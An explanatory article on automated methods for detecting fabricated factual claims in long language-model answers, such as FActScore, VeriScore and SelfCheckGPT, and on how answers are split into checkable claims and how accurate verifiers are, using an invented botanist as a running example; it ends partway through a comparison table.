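# Automated detection of fabricated factual claims in long answers by language models

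## What is a fabricated claim, and why check a long answer piece by piece?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next, using patterns learned from a huge amount of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. When a user asks one about the life of a scientist or the history of a drug, it writes several fluent paragraphs that may mix true statements with invented ones, such as a prize that nobody awarded or a book that nobody wrote. Researchers usually call these inventions "hallucinations", and they have built automated methods for finding them. People can also check the answers, but this is expensive. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about four dollars to have people check each machine-written biography, and the biographies averaged only 110 to 155 words.

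The errors are hard to spot by eye because they look like the text around them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a study of chatbot users' preferences, includes a small fact-check of 50 conversations. Twelve of the chatbot answers contained factual claims, and nine of those twelve had at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong figures or invented book titles credited to real authors. In two cases the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. Twelve answers are far too few to give an error rate, but they show the kind of mistake a checker has to catch.

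A long-form answer is a free-text answer of several sentences or more that contains many separate factual statements. A fabricated claim is a specific factual statement by the model that is false or has no basis, whatever led the model to produce it. Some of the literature uses "fabrication" more narrowly. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) separates "factual contradiction", such as the claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, from "factual fabrication", such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which no evidence exists. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), also a survey, keeps the same division. Here, "fabricated claim" covers both cases, because a reader who repeats either one is wrong and a checker has to catch both.

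The clause "whatever led the model to produce it" matters because identical errors can have different causes. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) describe two versions of the Llama 3 model that gave the same wrong answer to a medical exam question about a pregnant patient. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, one version kept changing its choice, which looks like guessing. The other kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Its error looks more like a misconception learned in training.

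Guessing alone can account for many errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The models answered almost the same share correctly, 24% for o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini declined to answer only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong.

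Outdated knowledge is another source of fabricated claims. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and which still named Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games. They do not count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data, but it is false and therefore a fabricated claim by the definition above. "Fabricated" is a little harsh for an out-of-date answer, but detection methods test only whether a statement is true, so a failed check is not evidence that the model guessed or meant to deceive.

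### True of the world, or faithful to a document?

The word "hallucination" came into this field from research on automatic summarisation, where it had a different meaning. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the source document. This definition tests faithfulness to the source, so a true sentence can still count as hallucinated. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of what summarisation systems added was correct, and sometimes useful as background.

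Truth and faithfulness to a source can also conflict. Bang and colleagues imagine a user who supplies a document placing the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the games took place. The answer "Mars" would be faithful to the document but false, while "Paris" would be true but unfaithful.

Developers measure whether answers are true and whether they are faithful to a supplied document separately. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training frontier models, lists SimpleQA Verified, which has 1,000 short questions for a model to answer from memory with no tools, and FACTS Grounding, which tests whether long answers stay within documents supplied to the model. Detecting fabricated claims involves checking whether they are true of the world, since a user who asks for a biography, for example, has usually supplied no document.

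A checking program, however, has no direct access to the world and can only compare a claim with text. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether a chosen source supports a statement, rather than whether the statement is true, because people disagree about which sources to trust. The text used for the comparison is the evidence source, and the model that makes the comparison is the verifier. In practice, a truth check is a faithfulness check against a document that the checker picked and the answering model may never have seen.

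The verdict "unsupported" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it leaves open, so a true statement can fail because the checker looked in the wrong place. Human checkers make this mistake too. One of Min and colleagues' annotators rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked on the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia confirms the claim on the newspaper's page but not on Arbore's.

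### Why one verdict is too coarse

In the biographies that ChatGPT wrote for Min and colleagues in 2023, the average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and the average answer contained about 35. About 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A single true-or-false verdict doesn't show which parts of such a sentence are supported, and a single verdict on the whole answer is even less informative. Suppose a much better model gets each piece of information right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. Only about half of its answers with 35 pieces of information would be free of error. A strict pass-or-fail rule would reject the other half, and would treat an answer with one wrong date the same as one that was entirely invented.

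The remedy is to count smaller things. An atomic claim is a short statement carrying one piece of information, taken from an answer so that a checker can test it alone. Factual precision is then a simple fraction:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

As an invented example, suppose a user asks about a botanist called Marta Ilves, and a model replies: "Marta Ilves, born in 1931, was an Estonian botanist who described 14 species of moss and won the 1987 Lindgren Medal. She wrote *Mosses of the Baltic*, published in 1974." The reply contains seven atomic claims. Suppose the medal and the publication date are fabricated and the other five claims are true.

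| | Atomic claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marta Ilves was Estonian | true |
| 2 | Marta Ilves was a botanist | true |
| 3 | Marta Ilves was born in 1931 | true |
| 4 | Marta Ilves described 14 species of moss | true |
| 5 | Marta Ilves won the 1987 Lindgren Medal | fabricated |
| 6 | Marta Ilves wrote *Mosses of the Baltic* | true |
| 7 | *Mosses of the Baltic* appeared in 1974 | fabricated |

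The whole answer counts as false, and so does each of its two sentences, because each contains one fabrication. Checking the seven claims separately gives a factual precision of 5/7, or 0.71, and identifies the two that need correcting.

The fraction gives every claim the same weight, so an invented medal lowers it no more than a wrong birth year. It also doesn't measure what the answer left out, so a reply consisting only of "Marta Ilves was a botanist" would score a perfect 1.

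Whole-answer measures also remain in use, for a decent reason: a reader may simply want to know how often an answer contains a mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports whether the model makes any error in a response, using conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models. The trouble starts when people treat the two kinds of count as interchangeable. In figures that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in 2025, from ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on, the older models o3 and GPT-4o made incorrect claims at nearly the same rate, 12.7% and 12.9%. Yet 22.0% of o3's answers contained at least one major error, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's, so the order flips. (The per-answer count includes major errors only, which accounts for some of the difference between the measures.)

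Refusals can distort the comparison much more. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often five models recommend software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned, 5.02%, though its difference from two other models was not statistically significant. It also had the lowest rate per answer, 2.15%, mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests.

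### Three ways to look for fabrications

The most direct methods check claims against outside evidence. A program splits the answer into atomic claims, searches a source for passages relevant to each one, and gives the claim and passages to a verifier, which is usually another language model. FActScore, the method of Min and colleagues, does this with Wikipedia. For Marta Ilves, the program would look for pages about her and her book and test the seven claims against them. This approach can catch an error that the model makes every time, because the evidence doesn't come from the model. However, it depends on what the source covers. If the source has nothing on Ilves, the verifier will label all seven claims unsupported, including the five true ones.

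Repeated sampling needs no outside text. The program asks the same model the same question many times, with some randomness switched on, and compares the replies. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SELFCHECKGPT*, drew 20 extra replies for each passage they tested. They reasoned that facts well covered in training will recur from reply to reply, while invented details will change. For example, the Lindgren Medal of 1987 might become a different prize in the next reply and vanish from the one after. The method works on any chatbot whose text one can read, with no access to its inner workings, but it is weak at catching errors that the model repeats in every reply. Ganesh and colleagues, who studied multiple-choice tests rather than long answers, concluded that existing detection techniques detect consistency, not correctness.

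In self-questioning, the model checks its own draft. The simplest version asks the model whether what it has just written is true. In more elaborate versions, of which chain-of-verification is the best known, the model writes questions about the draft ("When did *Mosses of the Baltic* appear?"), answers them, and revises the draft using the answers. The hope is that a short, direct question will produce a correct date where a long biography did not. Whether it does has to be tested, since the same model produces both the draft and the check.

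### When the checker is wrong

A verifier can mark a claim "supported" when it should fail (a false acceptance) or "unsupported" when it should pass (a false rejection). If the verifier passes the Lindgren Medal claim, perhaps because a retrieved page lists a winner with a similar name, the measured precision of the Ilves answer rises from 5/7 to 6/7. If it also fails the claim about 14 moss species, because no retrieved page gives a count, the measured precision drops back to 5/7. That is the correct value, although two of the seven verdicts are wrong. A verifier can therefore produce accurate averages while being unreliable on individual claims, so anyone who wants to delete or correct specific statements needs to know how accurate the verdicts on them are.

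The harm each error does depends on how the score is used. For a person reading a checked answer, a false acceptance is usually worse, because the invented medal is now marked as correct and the reader has less reason to look it up. A false rejection wastes a few minutes of searching or leads somebody to cut a true detail. If the score serves as a reward, meaning the number that training pushes a model to increase, a false acceptance rewards the model for fabricating. A false rejection penalises it for a true but badly documented statement, and over many rounds that could teach the model to avoid obscure facts. Min and colleagues found that when ChatGPT acted as verifier, most of its mistakes were false acceptances.

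Studies of checkers report two statistics again and again. Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when most claims are true. Two judges who each mark 90% of claims as true at random will agree 82% of the time, so an observed agreement of 91% yields a kappa of only 0.5. Human judges also disagree with each other. Manakul and colleagues had two annotators label 201 sentences as accurate, slightly inaccurate or badly inaccurate, and kappa was 0.595. It rose to 0.748 when the researchers merged the two grades of inaccuracy. By convention, researchers call these values "moderate" and "substantial" agreement.

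The area under the precision-recall curve applies to detectors that give each claim or sentence a suspicion score and let the user choose the cut-off for flagging it. At any cut-off, precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong items that are flagged. This precision describes the detector and is different from the factual precision of an answer. A lower cut-off catches more errors but usually raises more false alarms. The curve plots precision against recall at every cut-off, and the area under it summarizes the detector's performance in one number, with a maximum of 100 on the scale that Manakul and colleagues use.

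The baseline for this area is the score of random flagging, which equals the share of items that are wrong. In their data, 73% of the sentences contained an error, so random flagging scored 72.96, while their best method scored 93.42. When the task was to find the accurate sentences instead, random flagging scored 27.04 and the best method 67.09. An area of 73 would be a strong result on a collection where one claim in twenty is fabricated, but it is no better than chance on theirs.

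## How is an answer split into claims that can be checked?

Decomposition is the step that turns an answer into a list of atomic claims. A language model normally does this, following written instructions and a few examples. Mistakes at this step matter because the verifier usually receives only a claim and some evidence, not the original answer, so it can't restore a dropped condition or identify who "she" refers to.

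Most real answers are harder to split into checkable claims than the two sentences about Marta Ilves. For example, the reply might have continued: "It remains the most charming introduction to the subject, and beginners should read it first. Had she lived longer, she might have finished the second volume."

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into four steps, which a model carries out for one sentence at a time. In the first step, the model keeps only the parts of the sentence that evidence could settle. The two original Ilves sentences pass. The third is opinion and advice, so the model drops it. The fourth is a hypothetical, but it also implies that Ilves left a second volume unfinished, which can be checked. Deleting the whole sentence would leave that claim unchecked.

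The next step is decontextualisation, which means rewriting a sentence so that a reader can understand it without the text around it. "She wrote *Mosses of the Baltic*" becomes "Marta Ilves wrote *Mosses of the Baltic*". The model uses the user's question and two sentences on either side to identify "she". If these don't make it clear, the model has to report that instead of guessing. It then notes any relations that the split must preserve, such as cause, order in time, comparison and negation, before splitting the sentence into claims.

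Other systems, such as SAFE, a 2024 checker that searches Google for evidence, split the answer into claims first and then clarify vague references. Some references can't be clarified in either order because the answer doesn't include the missing detail. For example, it may mention "a systematic review" in a journal without saying which one.

### What the main designs extract

FActScore splits every sentence into short statements. This suits biographies, where nearly every clause states a fact. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out two problems with using it beyond biographies. FActScore leaves pronouns in place, so a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty yields a claim about "his" film credits that doesn't name him. It also extracts everything, including jokes, examples and personal anecdotes, so an answer loses marks for sentences that nobody could verify.

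SAFE reuses FActScore's splitting instructions and adds two passes, one to clarify vague references and one to filter out irrelevant claims. Song and colleagues report that the extra passes are slow and expensive (100 claims took 35 minutes with GPT-4) and that the relevance pass sometimes removes checkable claims. SAFE can also split answers too finely. It produced four overlapping claims from a remark that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world, the first being that Longwood House is a place.

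VeriScore, their replacement, extracts only verifiable claims. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with whatever times, places and other modifiers a reader needs to identify it. The model extracts claims one sentence at a time, and is given up to three sentences before the current one and one after. For question-answering tasks, it is also given the question. This context lets it resolve pronouns while it extracts, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting pass.

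The number of claims VeriScore extracts varies sensibly with the kind of text. Song and colleagues found about 2.1 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies, 0.9 in everyday chatbot conversations and 0.03 in short stories. Three raters also compared VeriScore's lists with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. The comparison somewhat favored VeriScore, because the researchers ran SAFE without its relevance pass to save time and money, and they asked raters to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to exclude.

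A drawback of this design is that it produces longer claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct, not political disagreement. Splitting the sentence would not help, because "the impeachment set a precedent" conveys very little information and "impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct" is an opinion. The claim therefore has to stay whole, and a single search has to find evidence for all of it.

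### Repairing a bad split

In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much information is lost when an answer is split into claims. They ran SAFE's extractor on answers to 14 real user prompts, and four annotators examined the resulting 451 claims. The annotators judged 12.68% of the claims incomplete. On average, the extractor produced 24.5 claims per answer and missed 1.24 relations of time or cause.

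One answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. The claim extracted from it included the fall in price but left out the condition. Of the incomplete claims, 51% were missing a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous name or term, and 6% left out what something was being compared with. Resolving pronouns gets most of the attention, but it would therefore fix well under half of the incomplete claims.

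VeriFact adds a stage that repairs the list of claims. A word-matching program finds stretches of the answer that appear in no claim, and three language models check these stretches for lost relations and the list for incomplete claims. A model then rewrites the incomplete claims and adds new ones for the lost relations. Each of the three models alone agreed poorly with the human annotators (average kappa 0.33), but accepting a flag from any of them caught 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing ones. The researchers tolerated false alarms because rewriting a sound claim usually leaves it sound.

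The method left 19.2% fewer incomplete claims than the best rival. The models flagged 85% of the missing claims, but the repair stage cut missing claims by only 37%, which suggests that writing a good replacement is harder than noticing a fault. Running three models over every list also takes more computation.

Simple rules can do some of this work with less computation. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a grammatical parser to find claims that contain two statements, pattern matching to find names, dates and numbers that the split dropped, and a similarity measure to find repeated claims. One example is a sentence about Albert Einstein publishing special relativity in 1905 and receiving the Nobel Prize in 1921. The split produces a second claim that begins with "He", which the repair step replaces with Einstein's name.

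Tran and colleagues prove that, if the parser makes no errors, repair by rules always finishes and never increases the number of compound claims. Neither guarantee holds when a language model repairs its own list, because it can create new compound claims while fixing old ones. In their tests, rules reduced the number of compound claims by 47–100%.

The check for dropped names misses some errors, though, because it accepts a name or date that appears anywhere on the list. The Einstein list passed even with "He" in the second claim, and a separate check had to catch the pronoun. A split that swapped the two dates would also pass.

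### Small claims or large ones?

Repairs of this kind tend to make claims longer, and a long claim can mix true details with false ones. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a statement that France has a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. If the claim keeps the date and the exclusion, a wrong year makes the whole claim fail, even if the population figure is right. Removing them makes the claim easier to check, but a verifier may then reject a correct figure because another source counts the overseas departments.

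TriQua tries to get both advantages by giving claims a structure. A simple fact becomes a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, is located in, Europe). A more complicated fact becomes a triple with labelled qualifiers, such as time, place or cause. The search engine and the verifier receive the triple and its qualifiers together so that they have the full context, and the verifier then marks which part is wrong. A fact with *m* qualifiers counts as *m* + 1 units, one for the triple and one for each qualifier. The program removes duplicates, and the score is the share of the remaining units that pass.

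*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting sentences where possible. The program replaces the pronouns in a sentence with what they refer to, then maps the links between the names, dates and other things in it. If the map is connected and no two items are more than three links apart, the verifier checks the sentence whole. Otherwise, it checks each link separately, still with the full sentence in view. When the evidence doesn't settle a link, the program writes a fuller claim and searches again. In the researchers' test data, 88.6% of the connected maps were within the three-link limit.

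In an invented example, an answer says that Marta Ilves won the Lindgren Medal in 1987 for her work on bog mosses. She did win it for that work, but in 1978. The designs would treat the answer's sentence roughly as follows.

| Design | What the verifier judges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Small separate claims | she won the medal; the medal dates from 1987; the medal was for work on bog mosses | 2 of 3 pass |
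| VeriScore | the full statement as one claim | 0 of 1 passes |
| TriQua | (Marta Ilves, won, Lindgren Medal), with time: 1987 and reason: work on bog mosses | 2 of 3 pass |
| ElementCheck | the full sentence, since its map is small and connected | the sentence fails |

Partial credit looks fair here, but less so if the medal itself is invented. TriQua fails only the units that contain words the verifier marked as wrong. If the verifier marks only the medal, the date and the reason would seem to pass, even though the award never happened.

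TriQua's measured gain is small so far. Liu and colleagues compared its scores with human scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. With the largest Qwen model, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by 0.082 on average, against 0.090 for VeriScore and 0.085 for RefChecker, which uses triples without qualifiers. TriQua had the smallest error with all five models they tried, although RefChecker sometimes ranked the answers slightly better. The human scores count atomic facts, which favours any method that counts small units. Biographies also contain few of the conditions and exclusions that qualifiers are meant to preserve, so the test may understate how well TriQua works on other kinds of text.

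ElementCheck was also tested on data that suits its design. Wang and colleagues report that it had the best average results across five groups of underlying models at a reasonable cost, but their main test set consists of 5,020 sentences with one label each, and ElementCheck also judges whole sentences. Because it gives one final verdict per sentence, it loses some of the detail that atomic claims were meant to provide.

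### True parts, false whole

Every claim on a list can be true while the answer misleads. Suppose a model writes: "In 1980 Ilves published a pamphlet accusing the Forestry Institute of draining protected bogs. The institute therefore dismissed her." Suppose that the institute really did dismiss her, but in 1976, when it closed her department. A plain split gives three claims:

1. Marta Ilves published a pamphlet in 1980.
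2. The pamphlet accused the Forestry Institute of draining protected bogs.
3. The Forestry Institute dismissed Marta Ilves.

All three claims are true, so factual precision is 1. But the passage still falsely describes retaliation, because the false link was in the word "therefore", which was lost when the passage was split into claims.

VeriFact's repair stage is designed to detect that "therefore" is missing from the claims and add one saying that the institute dismissed Ilves because of the pamphlet. That claim fails, and precision drops to 3/4. This is still a high score for a passage whose main point is false, but the list now contains the error. If the model had left out "therefore", most readers would still infer that the pamphlet led to the dismissal, but a program that looks for leftover words would find none. ElementCheck preserves causes stated within a sentence, but this causal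 link spans two sentences.

Liu and colleagues counted 1.24 missing relations per answer in the VeriFact study. No verifier would have examined these links, though most of them may well be true. The figure puts an upper limit on how often this kind of error could go undetected in such answers, but does not measure how often it does.

Splitting an answer can also obscure which person a claim is about. If Estonia also had a chess champion called Marta Ilves, an answer might give the botanist the chess player's titles. The claim "Marta Ilves won the national championship in 1962" contains no pronoun and reads well on its own, and a search will find a page that supports it. Every claim in the answer passes, even though the answer as a whole describes a person who never existed.

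Replacing "she" with a name doesn't help when two people share the name. Two other systems, Molecular Facts and DnDScore, focus on telling such people apart while adding as few words as possible, according to Liu and colleagues' review of earlier work in the TriQua paper. The claim would become "the botanist Marta Ilves won the national championship in 1962", which should fail the check. But the added description is itself a claim, so if the model wrongly called her a botanist, a true statement about the championship could fail too.

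*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a related error in real output. The researchers asked a model for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa. The model said that it had found little, suggested that the user might mean the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, and described her career instead. Most of the claims passed because they were true of Kiri Te Kanawa. A reader would notice the switch because the model announced it, but checking the claims one by one does not reveal it. The researchers told people who checked claims by hand to treat evidence about a namesake as inconclusive.

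### How reliable are the lists?

The most favourable evidence comes from Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. Two of the researchers read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They found 409 (99.8%) faithful to the answer. Thirteen (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text, and Gemini missed only three claims.

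That 3.2% is much lower than the 12.68% in the VeriFact study. Different extractors and subjects probably account for part of the gap, since a description of a mountain contains few conditions to lose. The two studies also measured different things. "The price of gold could drop by 20–50%" would pass a test of whether a claim makes sense by itself, even though it has lost the condition that made it reasonable.

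Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two people audited 300 of the items it extracted and agreed that 24 (8%) were not claims at all. The researchers balanced that sample across verdicts, so 8% isn't the rate in ordinary use. Some items on VeriScore's lists were just song titles.

An extractor can be highly faithful and still produce different lists from the same answer. Bouchard and colleagues checked whether each claim follows from the answer, and many different lists can meet that standard. For example, "Marta Ilves was an Estonian botanist" can be kept as one claim or split into two, and both versions are faithful. Requiring identical lists is also a very strict test. If a second run had an independent 97% chance of reproducing each claim word for word, a list of 25 claims would come out identical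 only 47% of the time. The responses that Amatya and colleagues tested had about that many claims, so their finding could reflect little more than small differences in wording. The two studies also used different extractors and different answers, so their figures don't describe the same system.

Small differences in splitting can still change a score. The original Ilves answer has a factual precision of 5/7, or 0.71. If the extractor keeps "Estonian botanist" as one claim, precision is 4/6, or 0.67. If it divides the invented medal into "won the Lindgren Medal" and "won a medal in 1987", precision is 5/8, or 0.63. All three lists are faithful to the answer, and the verifier makes no mistakes on any of them. Over several hundred answers, much of this variation should average out. It matters more when comparing two answers to the same question, because a gap of 0.08 may come from the split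 alone.

### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Splitting helps most when a sentence joins largely unrelated facts, as the Ilves sentences do. It also makes verdicts more consistent. Bouchard and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o grade the same material from four models. Agreement between the two graders (kappa) was 0.78 to 0.84 on claims, but only 0.63 to 0.70 on whole sentences. The researchers suggest that agreement was lower on sentences because a sentence can be partly right, so a grader has to decide how much error to allow.

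Splitting an answer into more claims makes the verdict worse past a certain point. Magomere and colleagues gave the same small Llama model different splitting instructions and measured how well the verdicts matched human labels. With FActScore's instructions, the model produced 22.9 claims per text on average, and the verdicts scored 65.5 out of 100. With VeriScore's, it produced 8.3 claims and the verdicts scored 69.8. The researchers' own splitter, which they trained using feedback from the verifier, produced 8.1 claims and scored 71.8. A system that produced only 1.7 claims per text scored 65.9, but it used different models, so the comparison isn't clean.

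Part of the reason is that a sentence in the sentence-level tests passed only if all its claims passed, so each extra claim added another chance of a false rejection. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently, a true sentence split into three claims fails 14% of the time, and one split into eleven fails 43% of the time. False rejections have less effect when the claims feed into an average such as factual precision, because each rejection then miscounts one claim instead of the whole sentence.

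The right size for a claim also depends on how the checker will use it. Bouchard and colleagues tested a method that turns each claim into a question and asks the model that question several times. One sentence called Katherine Ryan a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer, and one claim split from it was that she was an actor. The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has five correct answers, so a model that replies "comedian" has not contradicted the claim. Asking whether she was an actor reveals the expected answer. The full sentence leads to a better question, "Which professions has Katherine Ryan had?" In most of their tests, the method worked better on sentences than on claims.

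## How does FActScore check claims against Wikipedia, and how accurate is it?

FActScore rates a language model by its average factual precision over many answers. Min and colleagues ask the model for biographies of many people and check the claims against Wikipedia:

FActScore = average, over answered prompts, of (supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer)

Suppose a model receives three prompts and declines the first. The source supports 5 of the 7 claims in its answer to the second prompt and 9 of the 10 in its answer to the third. The score is the average of 0.71 and 0.90, or 0.81. It excludes the declined prompt and weights the two answers equally, although one is longer. The formula does not penalize omissions, but by default the released software lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten claims, according to a copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source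 software.

The formula relies on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because these consist mostly of specific, objective statements and can cover people from many countries and professions, both famous and obscure. They chose Wikipedia because it covers people fairly well and is reasonably consistent.

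Two human fact-checkers using Wikipedia still sometimes disagreed about a claim. In a sample of these disagreements, Min and colleagues attributed about 70% to real room for debate and only 21% to mistakes by the checkers. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, but the metal detector he patented in 1931 was not the first. Wikipedia also sometimes contradicts itself, giving both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See.

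### The 2023 human study

Min and colleagues had people check claims before automating the process. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over five levels of fame and four regions, and asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for a biography of each. Only PerplexityAI had a search engine. InstructGPT drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and human annotators corrected it. Freelance fact-checkers then labelled each claim Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. Two fact-checkers labelled the same answers for a tenth of the sample.

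| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Agreement between fact-checkers | 96% | 90% | 88% |

The agreement figures are raw percentages, with no correction for chance.

The Irrelevant label covers two kinds of claim. The first kind elaborates on another claim that is unsupported. For example, if an actress never appeared in a certain programme, the claim that the programme is a TV show is irrelevant to her biography. The second kind has nothing to do with the prompt, as when an answer about John Estes described the actor William Estes. This kind was common only with PerplexityAI, which often copied search results whether or not they fitted the question.

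FActScore counts irrelevant claims in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as false ones do. The effect is largest for PerplexityAI, whose irrelevant claims outnumbered its Not-supported ones. Leaving irrelevant claims out would raise its score from 71.5% to roughly 85%, and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to roughly 65%. PerplexityAI therefore lost a good part of its score to claims that did not belong in the biography, some of which were true.

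Precision fell steeply for less famous people. ChatGPT's fell from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the most obscure, and PerplexityAI's fell by half even though it had access to a search engine. The overall scores therefore depend heavily on the mix of people, and a sample spread evenly over levels of fame contains far more obscure people than most users would ask about.

Claims late in an answer were also less accurate than early ones for all three systems. Min and colleagues suggest this is because biographies tend to open with facts such as nationality and profession, which appear often in training data, and because an early error can lead to later ones. PerplexityAI included citations in 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so whether a sentence had a citation didn't help readers spot errors.

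### Four ways to automate the verdict

Automatic scoring costs roughly eight cents for a biography of the length ChatGPT wrote, compared with four dollars per answer for human checking. The eight-cent figure is based on an estimate of about one dollar per 100 sentences in the instructions on Ecosyste.ms. InstructGPT splits the answers into individual claims, and Min and colleagues compared four designs for the verifier that checks them.

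FActScore's simplest method gives a language model the claim followed by "True or False?", without any evidence. For the claim that Marta Ilves won the 1987 Lindgren Medal, the verdict would depend entirely on what the model learned about her in training.

The second design adds retrieval. A search program picks the five passages from the person's Wikipedia page that best match the claim, and the verifier reads them before answering the same question. Searching only that page excludes most material about other people with the same name, but the verifier will probably reject a true claim if Wikipedia records the fact only on another page.

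A third design hides one word or word fragment of the claim at a time instead of asking a question, and a separate model uses Wikipedia text to estimate how likely each hidden piece is. The claim passes if the average likelihood is above a fixed cut-off. This can correct a bias in the language model. For example, the question-based verifier accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian even with retrieved passages, apparently because of his name. The likelihood method rejected it, using a passage that calls him a Canadian architect.

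The last design combines retrieval with the likelihood method and passes a claim only if both accept it. This should let fewer false claims through, but a mistake by either method is now enough to reject a true claim.

Min and colleagues also tried turning each claim into a question and comparing answers. This worked less well because the questions were often vague and could have more than one correct answer, as with a question about Katherine Ryan's profession.

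### What "less than a 2% error rate" means

Min and colleagues report that their automatic version has an error rate below 2%. This rate is the difference between the average score (FActScore) that people gave a system and the average that the program gave it, not the share of individual verdicts that were wrong. The table shows the program's scores, with the difference in percentage points in brackets. "LLaMA" is a small version of Meta's open model trained to follow instructions.

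| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| LLaMA with retrieval | 56.6 (+14.1) | 75.4 (+17.1) | 71.6 (+0.1) |
| LLaMA, combined design | 41.1 (−1.4) | 58.7 (+0.4) | 61.6 (−9.9) |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6 (+5.1) | 65.1 (+6.8) | 72.3 (+0.8) |
| ChatGPT, combined design | 37.3 (−5.2) | 53.6 (−4.7) | 62.8 (−8.7) |

Retrieval makes the scores more accurate. Without it, ChatGPT gave its own biographies a score of 90.1%. But no single verifier comes within two percentage points of the human score for all three systems. Keeping the error below two points requires the combined LLaMA design for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and a different verifier for PerplexityAI. The researchers could tell which to use because they had the human scores, which somebody testing a new system would not have.

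Min and colleagues say the best design depends on the system being tested, and they recommend running two designs, combined LLaMA and ChatGPT with retrieval. Each ranked the three systems correctly, and a developer often needs only the ranking. Their evidence outside biographies is very thin. They had ChatGPT summarise ten papers on language processing and checked the summaries against an archive of such papers. The program gave the summaries a score of 73.6%, while people gave them 66.2%.

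### An exact average with a quarter of the verdicts wrong

In the Ilves example, a false acceptance and a false rejection cancelled out, and the same can happen in an average over many answers. An appendix to the FActScore paper measures individual verdicts with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the verifier's precision and recall in detecting unsupported claims. The verifiers worked from the human-corrected lists of claims, so errors in splitting answers into claims don't affect this score.

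| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every claim | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| LLaMA, combined design | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

These figures can be compared only within a column. *FaaF* (2024), a later paper on verifying facts in generated text, points out that F1 depends on the ratio of true to false claims, and PerplexityAI made fewer false claims.

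In the middle column, the two verifiers rank in the opposite order from what their averages suggest. For ChatGPT's biographies, combined LLaMA's average was within 0.4 points of the human average, while the average from ChatGPT with retrieval was 6.8 points too high. Yet combined LLaMA was clearly worse at judging individual claims. An invented example with similar numbers shows how this can happen. It has 100 claims, of which 60 are true and 40 are false.

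| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 12 | 11 |
| True claims rejected | 12 | 4 |
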